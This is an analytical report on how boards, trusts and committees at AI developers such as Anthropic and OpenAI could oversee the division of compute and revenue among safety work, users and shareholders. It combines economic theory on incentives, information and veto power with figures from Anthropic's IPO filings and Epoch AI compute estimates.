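# Governance bodies that oversee how AI developers divide revenue and compute between safety, users and shareholders

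## Who has a claim on an AI developer's money and computing power

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them, and computing power is the resource they most often run short of. Suppose one of these companies has several thousand chips free for a month. Its safety staff could use them to test a finished model for dangerous behaviour before release. Its product staff could use them to raise subscribers' usage limits on the current model. Its researchers could start training the next model a month early, which would please shareholders if that model sold well. The chips cannot do all of this at once, so somebody has to choose. A board of directors and, at some companies, a trust or special committee oversee that person. These bodies differ widely in how much of the choice they can see and whether they can change it.

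### Compute, surplus and the safety share

Compute is the computing capacity a developer uses to do research and to train and serve models. It consists mostly of specialised chips and their running time. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies.

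Developers use research compute for experiments and training, and experiments take most of it. Epoch AI compared three developers and found that final training runs, which produce the models released to users, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Serving compute, also called inference compute, runs the finished models when users send requests.

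Both kinds usually come out of one pool. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the documents Anthropic published before its initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and if demand exceeds that capacity, it can rent more at short notice only at a higher price per unit. Within a single month the total is therefore close to fixed, and giving chips to one purpose takes them from another. Models that run on a cloud partner's own service are an exception, because the developer may lack the operational control to move those chips to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out.

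Surplus is the revenue left after operating costs. A company can reinvest it, cut prices, spend it on safety work or pay it to the owners. Its size depends on which costs are deducted. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion. On Tom's Hardware's figures, it kept 66% of that, nearly $11 billion, after paying for marketing, sales partners and the cost of serving customers. It then spent more than that amount, chiefly on research and development, and finished the half-year with an operating loss of $693 million, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. By the accounting definition there was no surplus to divide, but the research spending was itself a choice about how to use the nearly $11 billion, although competition limited that choice. Operating profit can also change sharply between quarters. The Tech Portal's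 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a loss of $567 million for the third, so a committee dividing operating profit would have had nothing to allocate for the third quarter.

The safety share is the part of a developer's compute or spending that goes to safety work, and it means little unless readers know what total it is measured against. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve users and 50 for research, including 5 for final training runs. (Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025.) If safety staff use another 5 of the research units, the company can truthfully say that safety gets 5% of its compute, 10% of its research compute, or as much compute as its final training runs. The total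 is also uncertain. Epoch AI judges that the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by around 10 to 25% depending on whether they include the compute that cloud partners use to run the developers' models.

### What safety staff, users and shareholders want

Safety work includes research into how models behave and how people can control them, tests before release, monitoring of models in use, and security against theft and intrusion. All of it needs staff, and much of it needs chips. Most of the people who benefit are outside the company, and many have never used its products, so safety staff have to argue for them inside the company. Safety can also take time, which safety budgets don't record. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns while it was racing to meet demand for its Claude models.

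Users want low prices, generous limits, reliable service and, in many cases, free access. When compute runs short, they can lose reliability or access. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives the uptime of the interface through which other firms' software uses Claude as 98.95% over the 90 days to April 8. That is roughly 23 hours of outage, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime that established cloud providers typically maintain. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for a $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for its new model, Astra, was straining its systems, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).

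Different groups of users also compete with each other for money and compute. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free compute for coding and business products. Free users compete with paying ones too. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for serving paying customers.

Shareholders want growth and an eventual return. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had made an operating loss in its latest quarter, so that price depends almost entirely on profits that investors expect later. The article quotes Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, who described investors as already anxious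 about whether AI spending will earn a return.

The interests of safety, users and shareholders partly overlap. Shareholders gain when users get good service and pay for it, and they would lose heavily from a serious accident. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised the company, reports that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go together and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. That may well be right over ten years, but a developer can still face a conflict in the short term, such as whether to use a block of chips for another round of safety tests, which brings in no revenue, when a rival is about to release a better model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's commitments to come when the public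 benefit becomes costly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report.

### The ordinary chain of decision

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which supervises the executives who run the business. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how this works at start-ups funded by venture capital. The investors ask for board seats to protect their money. Through the board they can influence senior appointments, the budget and the company's long-term direction, including its sale. The board answers to the shareholders, and a handful of investment firms often hold most of the votes.

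A board committee is a small group of directors to which the full board assigns a subject, such as auditing or executive pay. It reports to the board and has the powers that the board or the company's charter gives it, which may be limited to giving advice. Fan and Nguyen want lawmakers to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety.

Governance bodies would not normally deal with a request as small as a month's use of some chips. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), drawing on conversations with ten current and former employees. People close to the company told the paper that researchers who worked on anything other than language models were often refused compute or given too little to validate their ideas. The paper linked this change to competition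 and to the need to justify a valuation of $500 billion. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account and said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend most of its compute on research and still give particular teams too little. Neither includes a figure for safety. The episode does show fairly well that a few executives make these decisions, request by request, so a board that approves an annual budget may never hear of a refusal.

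A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of a PBC can defend heavy spending on safety tests by pointing to the people it protects, whereas directors of an ordinary company would be expected to explain how the spending eventually benefits shareholders.

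The duty sets no proportions, however. A board could give safety 1% or 30% of the company's compute and claim in either case to have balanced the three interests, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove it wrong. Under the PBC form, shareholders still elect the directors unless the company adds some other arrangement, and only shareholders with a large enough stake may sue over the balance.

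### Where accountability is weak

The people who decide how an AI developer divides its money and computing power often own many of its shares. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and one of its seven founders, kept about 240.8 million shares after the offering, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept nearly as many. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has only 9,410 shares, though a charitable fund he set up expressed an interest in buying up to $300 million worth. Companies usually treat share ownership as a remedy for bad management because it gives managers the same interest as the owners. Here the owners are one claimant among several, so share ownership also gives managers a reason to favor shareholders over safety and users. The founders' promise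 to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which HeadTopics mentions, weakens this personal motive somewhat but does not remove it, because a higher share price would also give them more to donate.

Outsiders cannot see how AI developers divide their money and compute. Anthropic's prospectus made its accounts public, but the three main costs that Tom's Hardware found there are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work is not listed separately among them, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. When a developer belongs to a larger company, even its total compute is unclear. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between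 DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips DeepMind's safety staff use still could not work out what share of the laboratory's compute that represents.

Safety work is also hard to measure, even for the company doing it. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as either safety or product spending. If one accepts the view of Anthropic's founders that leadership in safety depends on leadership in technology, much ordinary model development could also count as safety spending. Results are hard to measure too. A product team can count subscriptions, but a safety team that has done its job well often cannot prove that an accident would have happened without its work. That leaves the amount of money or compute spent as the measure, but a company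 can spend a great deal on poor tests.

Users and the public have no vote, but users can leave. The founder of the software firm Retool preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of outages, according to The Decoder, and a company will notice if enough customers do the same. This gives users some influence over price and reliability but very little over safety, which they can't easily observe. People who aren't customers lack even that influence, and buying shares in Anthropic would not give them much. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Another single share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, as The Tech Portal notes.

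### Power over seats, releases and resources

Several AI developers have set up bodies to consider safety or the public interest, but these bodies usually have no influence over budgets, or only indirect influence.

Some bodies influence the division of compute only indirectly, by deciding who sits on the board. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Its trustees choose directors, the directors appoint executives and approve a budget, and the executives allocate the compute. Trustees who disliked the allocation could replace directors, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute about a month's testing, and they would first have to learn of the dispute. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

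Other bodies decide whether a model may be released to users. For example, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can hold back a release. This power affects resources only when the committee will not clear a model until certain tests are complete, which gives executives a strong reason to give the testers the chips they need. It helps work tied to a particular model that is nearly ready, but not research that might produce results in five years or subscribers who have reached a usage limit.

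An allocation body is a standing board, trust or committee that advises on or decides how a developer divides its compute among safety, serving users and building the next model. It could reserve chips for safety testing before anyone asked for them. Without other powers, though, it could fund a test and still be unable to stop the release of a model that failed. No leading AI developer has publicly announced a body whose stated job is allocation. Company boards have the formal power because they approve budgets, but they exercise it over totals and alongside their other duties.

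## What economic and legal theory predicts about such bodies

No leading AI developer is known to have an allocation body, so predictions about one have to rest on research into other organisations. Economists have studied how workers divide their effort, why particular groups own firms and how much a supervisor gains from a veto, using examples such as schoolteachers, sales staff and school budgets in Oregon. Legal scholars have written directly about OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly asking whether the companies' unusual boards and trusts can withstand commercial pressure.

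### Why effort moves to the task that a company can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by taking time from the other. The paper opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but the model supports the critics, who expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

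A bonus for a measured task draws time away from unmeasured ones, and the best bonus allows for that loss. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per hour is B1 − s × B2, where B1 is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B2 is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the time taken from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour of an executive's attention is worth $100 when spent on serving users, which is measured, and $80 when spent on safety, which is not. If each hour added to the first takes half an hour from the second, the bonus should be $60. If an hour on safety is worth $200, the bonus should be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when a job is worthless unless the worker does some of the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task.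 This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

At an AI developer, safety is the hard-to-measure task. Shares act as a large bonus for whatever raises the share price, so the model implies that the people who divide the compute should be given few of them. Anthropic's chief compute officer holds many shares as one of its founders.

A company can also protect the unmeasured task by limiting the task that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict workers' outside activities most tightly where performance inside the firm is hardest to measure. Reserving chips that product staff cannot use would be such a limit, and this is probably the best theoretical argument for an allocation body. The reserve would secure chips for safety staff but would not improve their tests.

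### Why investors usually own the company

Another response would be to change the owners. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, explained in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why investors own most large firms but not all of them. Investors, workers, suppliers or customers could own a firm. Groups that don't own it have to protect themselves through contracts, which work badly if the firm has a monopoly or knows much more than they do. Ownership has costs too, because owners must watch the managers, agree among themselves and bear the risk. Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group makes the combined costs of contracts and ownership lowest. Farmers often own the cooperative that buys their crop, since they might otherwise face a single local buyer and they want much the same things from it. Investors often become the owners because they easily agree on wanting a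 return.

AI users are poor candidates on this account, because they can switch to another developer and want different things from it. The people whom an accident might harm are even weaker candidates, since many are not customers. Hansmann's explanation of nonprofits comes closer to their situation. He argues that buyers who cannot judge what they are getting may trust an organisation more if it has no owners who would profit from cheating them.

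A foundation that controls a business tries to combine this protection with access to investors' money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reviews research by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen on such firms, which are more common in Europe than in America. These firms have done relatively well as businesses, and some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help protect the mission. OpenAI has little of that separation, since nearly every director of its foundation also sits on the company's board (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

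### How much a committee can learn from management

If ownership stays as it is, a committee has to influence managers whose interests differ from its own, and it depends on them for most of its facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the facts and a decider who acts on the adviser's report. When their interests differ, the report reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get wider as their interests differ more.

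Suppose a round of safety tests needs between 0 and 100 chips, with every number equally likely, and only management knows the number. A committee wants to grant exactly what the tests need, while management always wants it to grant 10 fewer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the grant and its target. If the committee believed exact figures, management would report 10 too few. The committee would learn to add 10, management would subtract more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Management can still say credibly whether the need is above 70. The committee then grants the middle of the reported range, which is 85 if the need is above 70 and 35 if it is not. When the need is exactly 70, management wants 60, which is halfway between the two grants, so it gains nothing by lying. If management wanted only 5 fewer chips, it could credibly distinguish three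 ranges. If it wanted 25 fewer or more, it could tell the committee nothing useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

The same reasoning applies when the committee advises and management decides. Managers will discount advice from members known to always want more safety spending, so advisory power is weakest where the committee and management disagree most. This makes choosing members difficult, because people without shares in the company have less reason to favour shareholders, but their interests are also further from management's, so management will tell them less.

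Access to records would help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes situations in which an informed party can say anything from those in which it can withhold evidence but not falsify it. In the second kind, silence is informative because managers with good figures will want to show them. A committee can therefore suspect the worst when figures are missing, provided it knows they exist. This could work for logs of past chip use, but not for a forecast of how many chips next year's tests will need, because there is nothing yet to check the forecast against.

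*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a related distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information. A committee might have the power to block any allocation of compute but learn the facts in only two cases out of ten. In the other eight, it has nothing to compare management's proposal with. Blocking all eight would stop good proposals along with bad ones, so a sensible committee lets them through, and management in effect decides them. If the committee agrees with management in half of the cases where it does learn the facts, its knowledge changes only one decision in ten on average.

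OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no staff of its own, which matters because more staff would let a committee learn the facts more often. But Aghion and Tirole also pointed out that managers have less reason to work hard at finding good proposals if they expect a well-informed superior to overrule them.

### What an approval right is worth

Even a committee with full information may gain little from a veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies, usually set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that officials want to spend as much as possible. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget officials can get approved. If rejection would close the schools, most parents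 will accept a budget well above the one they want. In Oregon, the fallback for school districts grew by 6% a year from a base related to spending in 1916. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low base in 1916 would later spend more than districts with a high one. They were still preparing a test of this when they published.

In an AI developer, the proposer would probably want to spend less on safety than the committee does, so the model applies in reverse. In this example, management wants a safety share of 2% of total compute and the committee wants 20%. Management makes one proposal, which the committee can only accept or refuse. If the committee refuses, the default budget takes effect. The example assumes that the committee's preferences are symmetric, so it dislikes a share of 25% exactly as much as one of 15%, and that it accepts any proposal it likes at least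 as much as the default.

| Default budget | Shares the committee would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 40% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% to 35% | 5% |
| 15% | 15% to 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% only | 20% |
| 30% | 10% to 30% | 10% |

Management always proposes the share closest to 2% that the committee will accept. With a default of 0%, the committee prefers 2% to nothing, so management gets what it would have chosen if the committee didn't exist. With a default of 15%, the committee refuses anything lower and safety receives 15%, although the committee's right to refuse is the same as before. The symmetry assumption matters only in the last row, where the default of 30% is ten points above the committee's preferred share. The committee will therefore accept 10%, which is ten points below it. A very generous default can thus leave safety with less than a moderate one would.

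Letting the committee make the proposal would change little. If management's preferences are also symmetric and the default is 0%, management will accept at most 4%, because that is as far above its preferred 2% as 0% is below it. With a default of 5% or 15%, the result is the same whoever proposes.

The wording of a rule can therefore matter more than how strict it sounds. The protective-sounding rule "No compute for safety without the committee's consent" sets the default at zero. Romer and Rosenthal similarly objected to proposals for zero-base reviews of US government programmes, which they thought might strengthen agencies that wanted larger budgets. Last year's budget is a safer default, but it only protects the current share. If the default is a fixed number of chips, its share of compute falls as the developer grows. Five units are 5% of a developer's compute when it has 100 units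 but only 1.7% when it has 300, by which point management can again get the 2% it wants.

The model covers a single vote between parties who know each other's preferences. A committee that meets every year might refuse a poor offer to win a better one later, but it would need a default it could tolerate in the meantime.

### Whether commercial pressure wears the structures down

A good default helps only while the company keeps it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call public companies' gradual abandonment of social commitments "amoral drift". According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the term to AI companies, in December 2023. In Hart and Zingales's account, a takeover bidder can offer shareholders a high price because it plans to drop a company's costly safeguards. A shareholder with a tiny fraction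 of the votes cannot change the outcome and feels little responsibility for it, so she sells, even if she would prefer the safeguards to stay. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the safeguards first. Many directors also believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so drift can happen without any bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from scattered shareholders, for example through shares with extra votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, but the Harvard chapter argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. It is more concerned about "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with a large interest in a company's profits. An AI developer cannot quickly replace its best researchers or its source of computing power. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the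 chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back within five days (Time, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*).

That episode fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Fan and Nguyen quote the signers' complaint that the board had "undermined our mission and company". Some may have signed to protect their shares, others out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board incompetent. Fan and Nguyen partly blame the governance structures themselves, which they call conflict-laden, and ask whether companies that write public goals into their governance risk neglecting ordinary governance practice.

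Courts are unlikely to stop the drift. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to directors who decide carefully and without a conflict of interest, and in Delaware the rule covers how directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against its public purpose.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, worry about guardians with too much freedom. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice. Their cautionary example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused to renew an Israeli licence against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in June 2026, before the share offering, when a large enough majority of investors could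 end the trust. He told Gioino that he expected trustees to "back off" from plans that investors strongly opposed. Someone worried about drift would expect this too, but would see it as the problem.

An allocation body's decisions would be less likely to provoke a revolt than a dismissal would, because shifting a few percentage points of compute threatens nobody's job. But its requirements would be more exposed to slow erosion, since staff and investors could ask it to require a little less in every annual budget.

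Commercial pressure could also work in safety's favour. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that public investors could come to support safety, since Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code and the company depends on agents that are hard to supervise. This is plausible for accidents that would hurt the share price, but investors have much less reason to pay for research into harms that would fall on other people years later. Drift theory also has a weakness, because it predicts the direction of change but not its speed. A trust that resisted drift for ten years would not refute it, and Europe's foundation-owned firms suggest that some structures last much longer than that.

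### The case for leaving the division to management

If committees learn little and give way under pressure, a company might do better to let its executives divide the compute and hold them responsible for the results, partly because executives can decide faster. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, and Romer and Rosenthal accept that giving one party control of the agenda reduces the time and effort of deciding. This argument is persuasive for a request to use some chips next week, but weaker against a minimum safety share that a committee approves once a year, particularly at a company that, like Anthropic, buys its capacity long in advance.

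Executives also know more than a committee does about matters such as which experiment will fail for lack of chips. According to Aghion and Tirole, they will look harder for good uses of compute if they expect to keep control of it. A committee should therefore probably let them choose between one safety test and another. But technical knowledge doesn't settle how much outsiders' safety should count against shareholders' returns, and executives who own a great many shares are poorly placed to decide that alone.

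The last reason to prefer a single decider is accountability. When executives and a committee share a decision, each can blame the other after an accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom give this concern some formal support, because in their model each task should be the responsibility of one person. But they also conclude that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An executive responsible for both growth and safety has both kinds, so their result supports a separate head of safety with a protected supply of chips at least as much as it supports a single decider. Even a single decider is accountable only to people who can see the decision. Shareholders see revenue every quarter, and unless a company also publishes the share of its resources that goes to safety, they will judge its executives on revenue.

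## What company accounts and outside estimates show about the division

Anthropic's share offering produced the first detailed public accounts of a leading American AI developer that is not part of a larger group. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly results. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not take place this year. Google, Meta and SpaceX each publish accounts for the whole group, and the AI laboratory is only one part of it. Outsiders know about compute at these other companies only from leaks, executives' occasional statements and estimates.

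### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, although revenue has grown much faster.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | about 59% |

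The half-year figures come from the October 2026 prospectus, as The Indian Express reported them. The full-year 2025 revenue comes from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the compute cost from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. The revenue for that quarter comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the compute figure from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

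Tom's Hardware used the accounts to make a rough split of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. It calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27% and free access at most another 7%. That leaves at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with about 52% a year earlier. Only the cost of serving paying customers comes directly from the accounts, and the other two figures are the outlet's estimates. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so a good part of the 66% may have gone to running finished models for Anthropic's staff.

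In the third quarter Anthropic ran short of chips and paid a premium for more. About half of its compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments. The company gave these as a main reason for its operating loss, so shareholders paid for much of the shortage. Users gained from lower prices in the same quarter, which did not require a governance body. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced the company to charge less.

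Anthropic has already committed to much of its future compute spending. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion by 10 November. Some run to 2045, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Nearly all of the total is for compute and infrastructure, and the largest contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A committee that started work today could do little to move this money into salaries or lower prices, but it could still influence what the chips are used for.

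### Estimates for other developers and for 2025

For the other developers, the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026. They cover all the compute each developer used for research, training and serving in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the true figure lies within the range.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
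| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales and the power each type of chip needs. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. The result, 1.64 million, was very close to the first estimate.

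Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because a rival's figure may be biased, Epoch AI widened its range. Two large Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, which fits a total above a million once Anthropic's other chips are added. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or a difference in accounting could explain this gap.

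Epoch AI also estimated how Anthropic's 2025 spending was divided, before the company published any accounts. It put research compute at $4.1 billion, or 42% of the total, inference at $2.7 billion, and everything else, including staff, at $2.9 billion. For two Chinese developers, Epoch AI used their listing documents. Research compute was 45% of spending at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% at Z.ai in the first six.

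Anthropic's filing has since superseded some of these numbers. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, while the company recorded $7.3 billion. The filing's category also covers data-centre facilities, equipment leases and energy, which may account for the difference. The gap in total spending is larger. Epoch AI's figure is $9.7 billion, but the filing's revenue of $4.59 billion and operating loss of $8.06 billion imply operating costs of about $12.65 billion. Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and the projected loss left out depreciation. Companies often leave share-based pay out of such projections too, whereas an operating loss includes both. These omissions probably explain much of the gap. The filing is the better source for total compute and total costs, but the $4.1 billion figure is still the best available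 estimate of research compute in 2025.

### The missing safety share and the count of publications

None of these accounts or estimates shows the share that goes to safety. Anthropic disclosed $2.0 billion of charges for its donation matching programme in the third quarter, equal to about a fifth of that quarter's compute costs, but its accounts don't show what it spent on safety. Mowshowitz complains that the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company did report one such sacrifice when it delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve protection against theft.

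*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counts publications because spending figures are not available. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He gave each title to a Gemini model, which assigned probabilities to safety, capabilities and other topics. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share had changed over time.

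The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. He cautioned that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and that Anthropic's staff may simply have started writing more about products such as its coding tool.

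Readers pointed out further problems in replies to a cross-posted version of the study. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that laboratories rarely publish research that improves their leading models. If so, the count omits most of the work that competes with safety for chips at all three companies, and collecting public papers more thoroughly would not fix this.

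Even a complete list of publications would be a poor measure of compute, because Finke counts each publication once, whether it reports a few days' work on a handful of chips or a month's work on thousands. The decline at Anthropic is weak evidence that safety staff there received fewer chips, but it is a reason to ask the company for its figures.

### What a 10% rule would be worth

Suppose a committee had persuaded Anthropic to give safety 10% in 2025. What it had won would depend on the denominator.

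| Denominator | Total in 2025 | 10% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $410 million |
| All compute | $7.3 billion | $730 million |
| All operating costs | $12.65 billion | $1,265 million |

The broadest rule is worth three times as much as the narrowest.

A safety spending rule based on all operating costs would presumably count salaries, so a company could meet it by hiring safety staff and still deny them the chips for a large experiment. A rule based on compute would guarantee the chips, but the company might not employ anyone to use them. Safety work needs both, so a committee would do better to set separate minimums for compute and staff than to rely on a single percentage.

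Growth in compute also reduces the share that a fixed budget represents. Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a budget frozen at $410 million a year would have fallen from 10% of research compute to about 3.5%. Any pledge of a percentage, including OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute, therefore needs to specify a date.

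Safety's share of compute can also differ depending on whether it is measured in dollars or chips. A developer might rent 90 units of compute at $1 each under long contracts and 10 more at short notice for $2 each. If it assigns the 10 expensive units to safety, safety has 10% of the chips but 18% of the bill. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which has a mix of long and short contracts. Chip-hours, adjusted for the power of each chip, would be harder to inflate, and the company must already keep some record of them to run its shared pool.

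### Work that serves safety and the product

The amount that counts as safety work is as uncertain as the total. Better protection against theft keeps a dangerous model from people who might misuse it, but it also protects Anthropic's main product from competitors, and the month's delay served both purposes.

Action against misuse similarly serves both safety and the business. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reported. On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Cutting off a customer who is preparing a cyberattack costs Anthropic a sale and protects other people, so it is clearly safety work. Cutting off a competitor that uses Claude's answers to train its own model mainly protects the business,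 though the same staff may do both.

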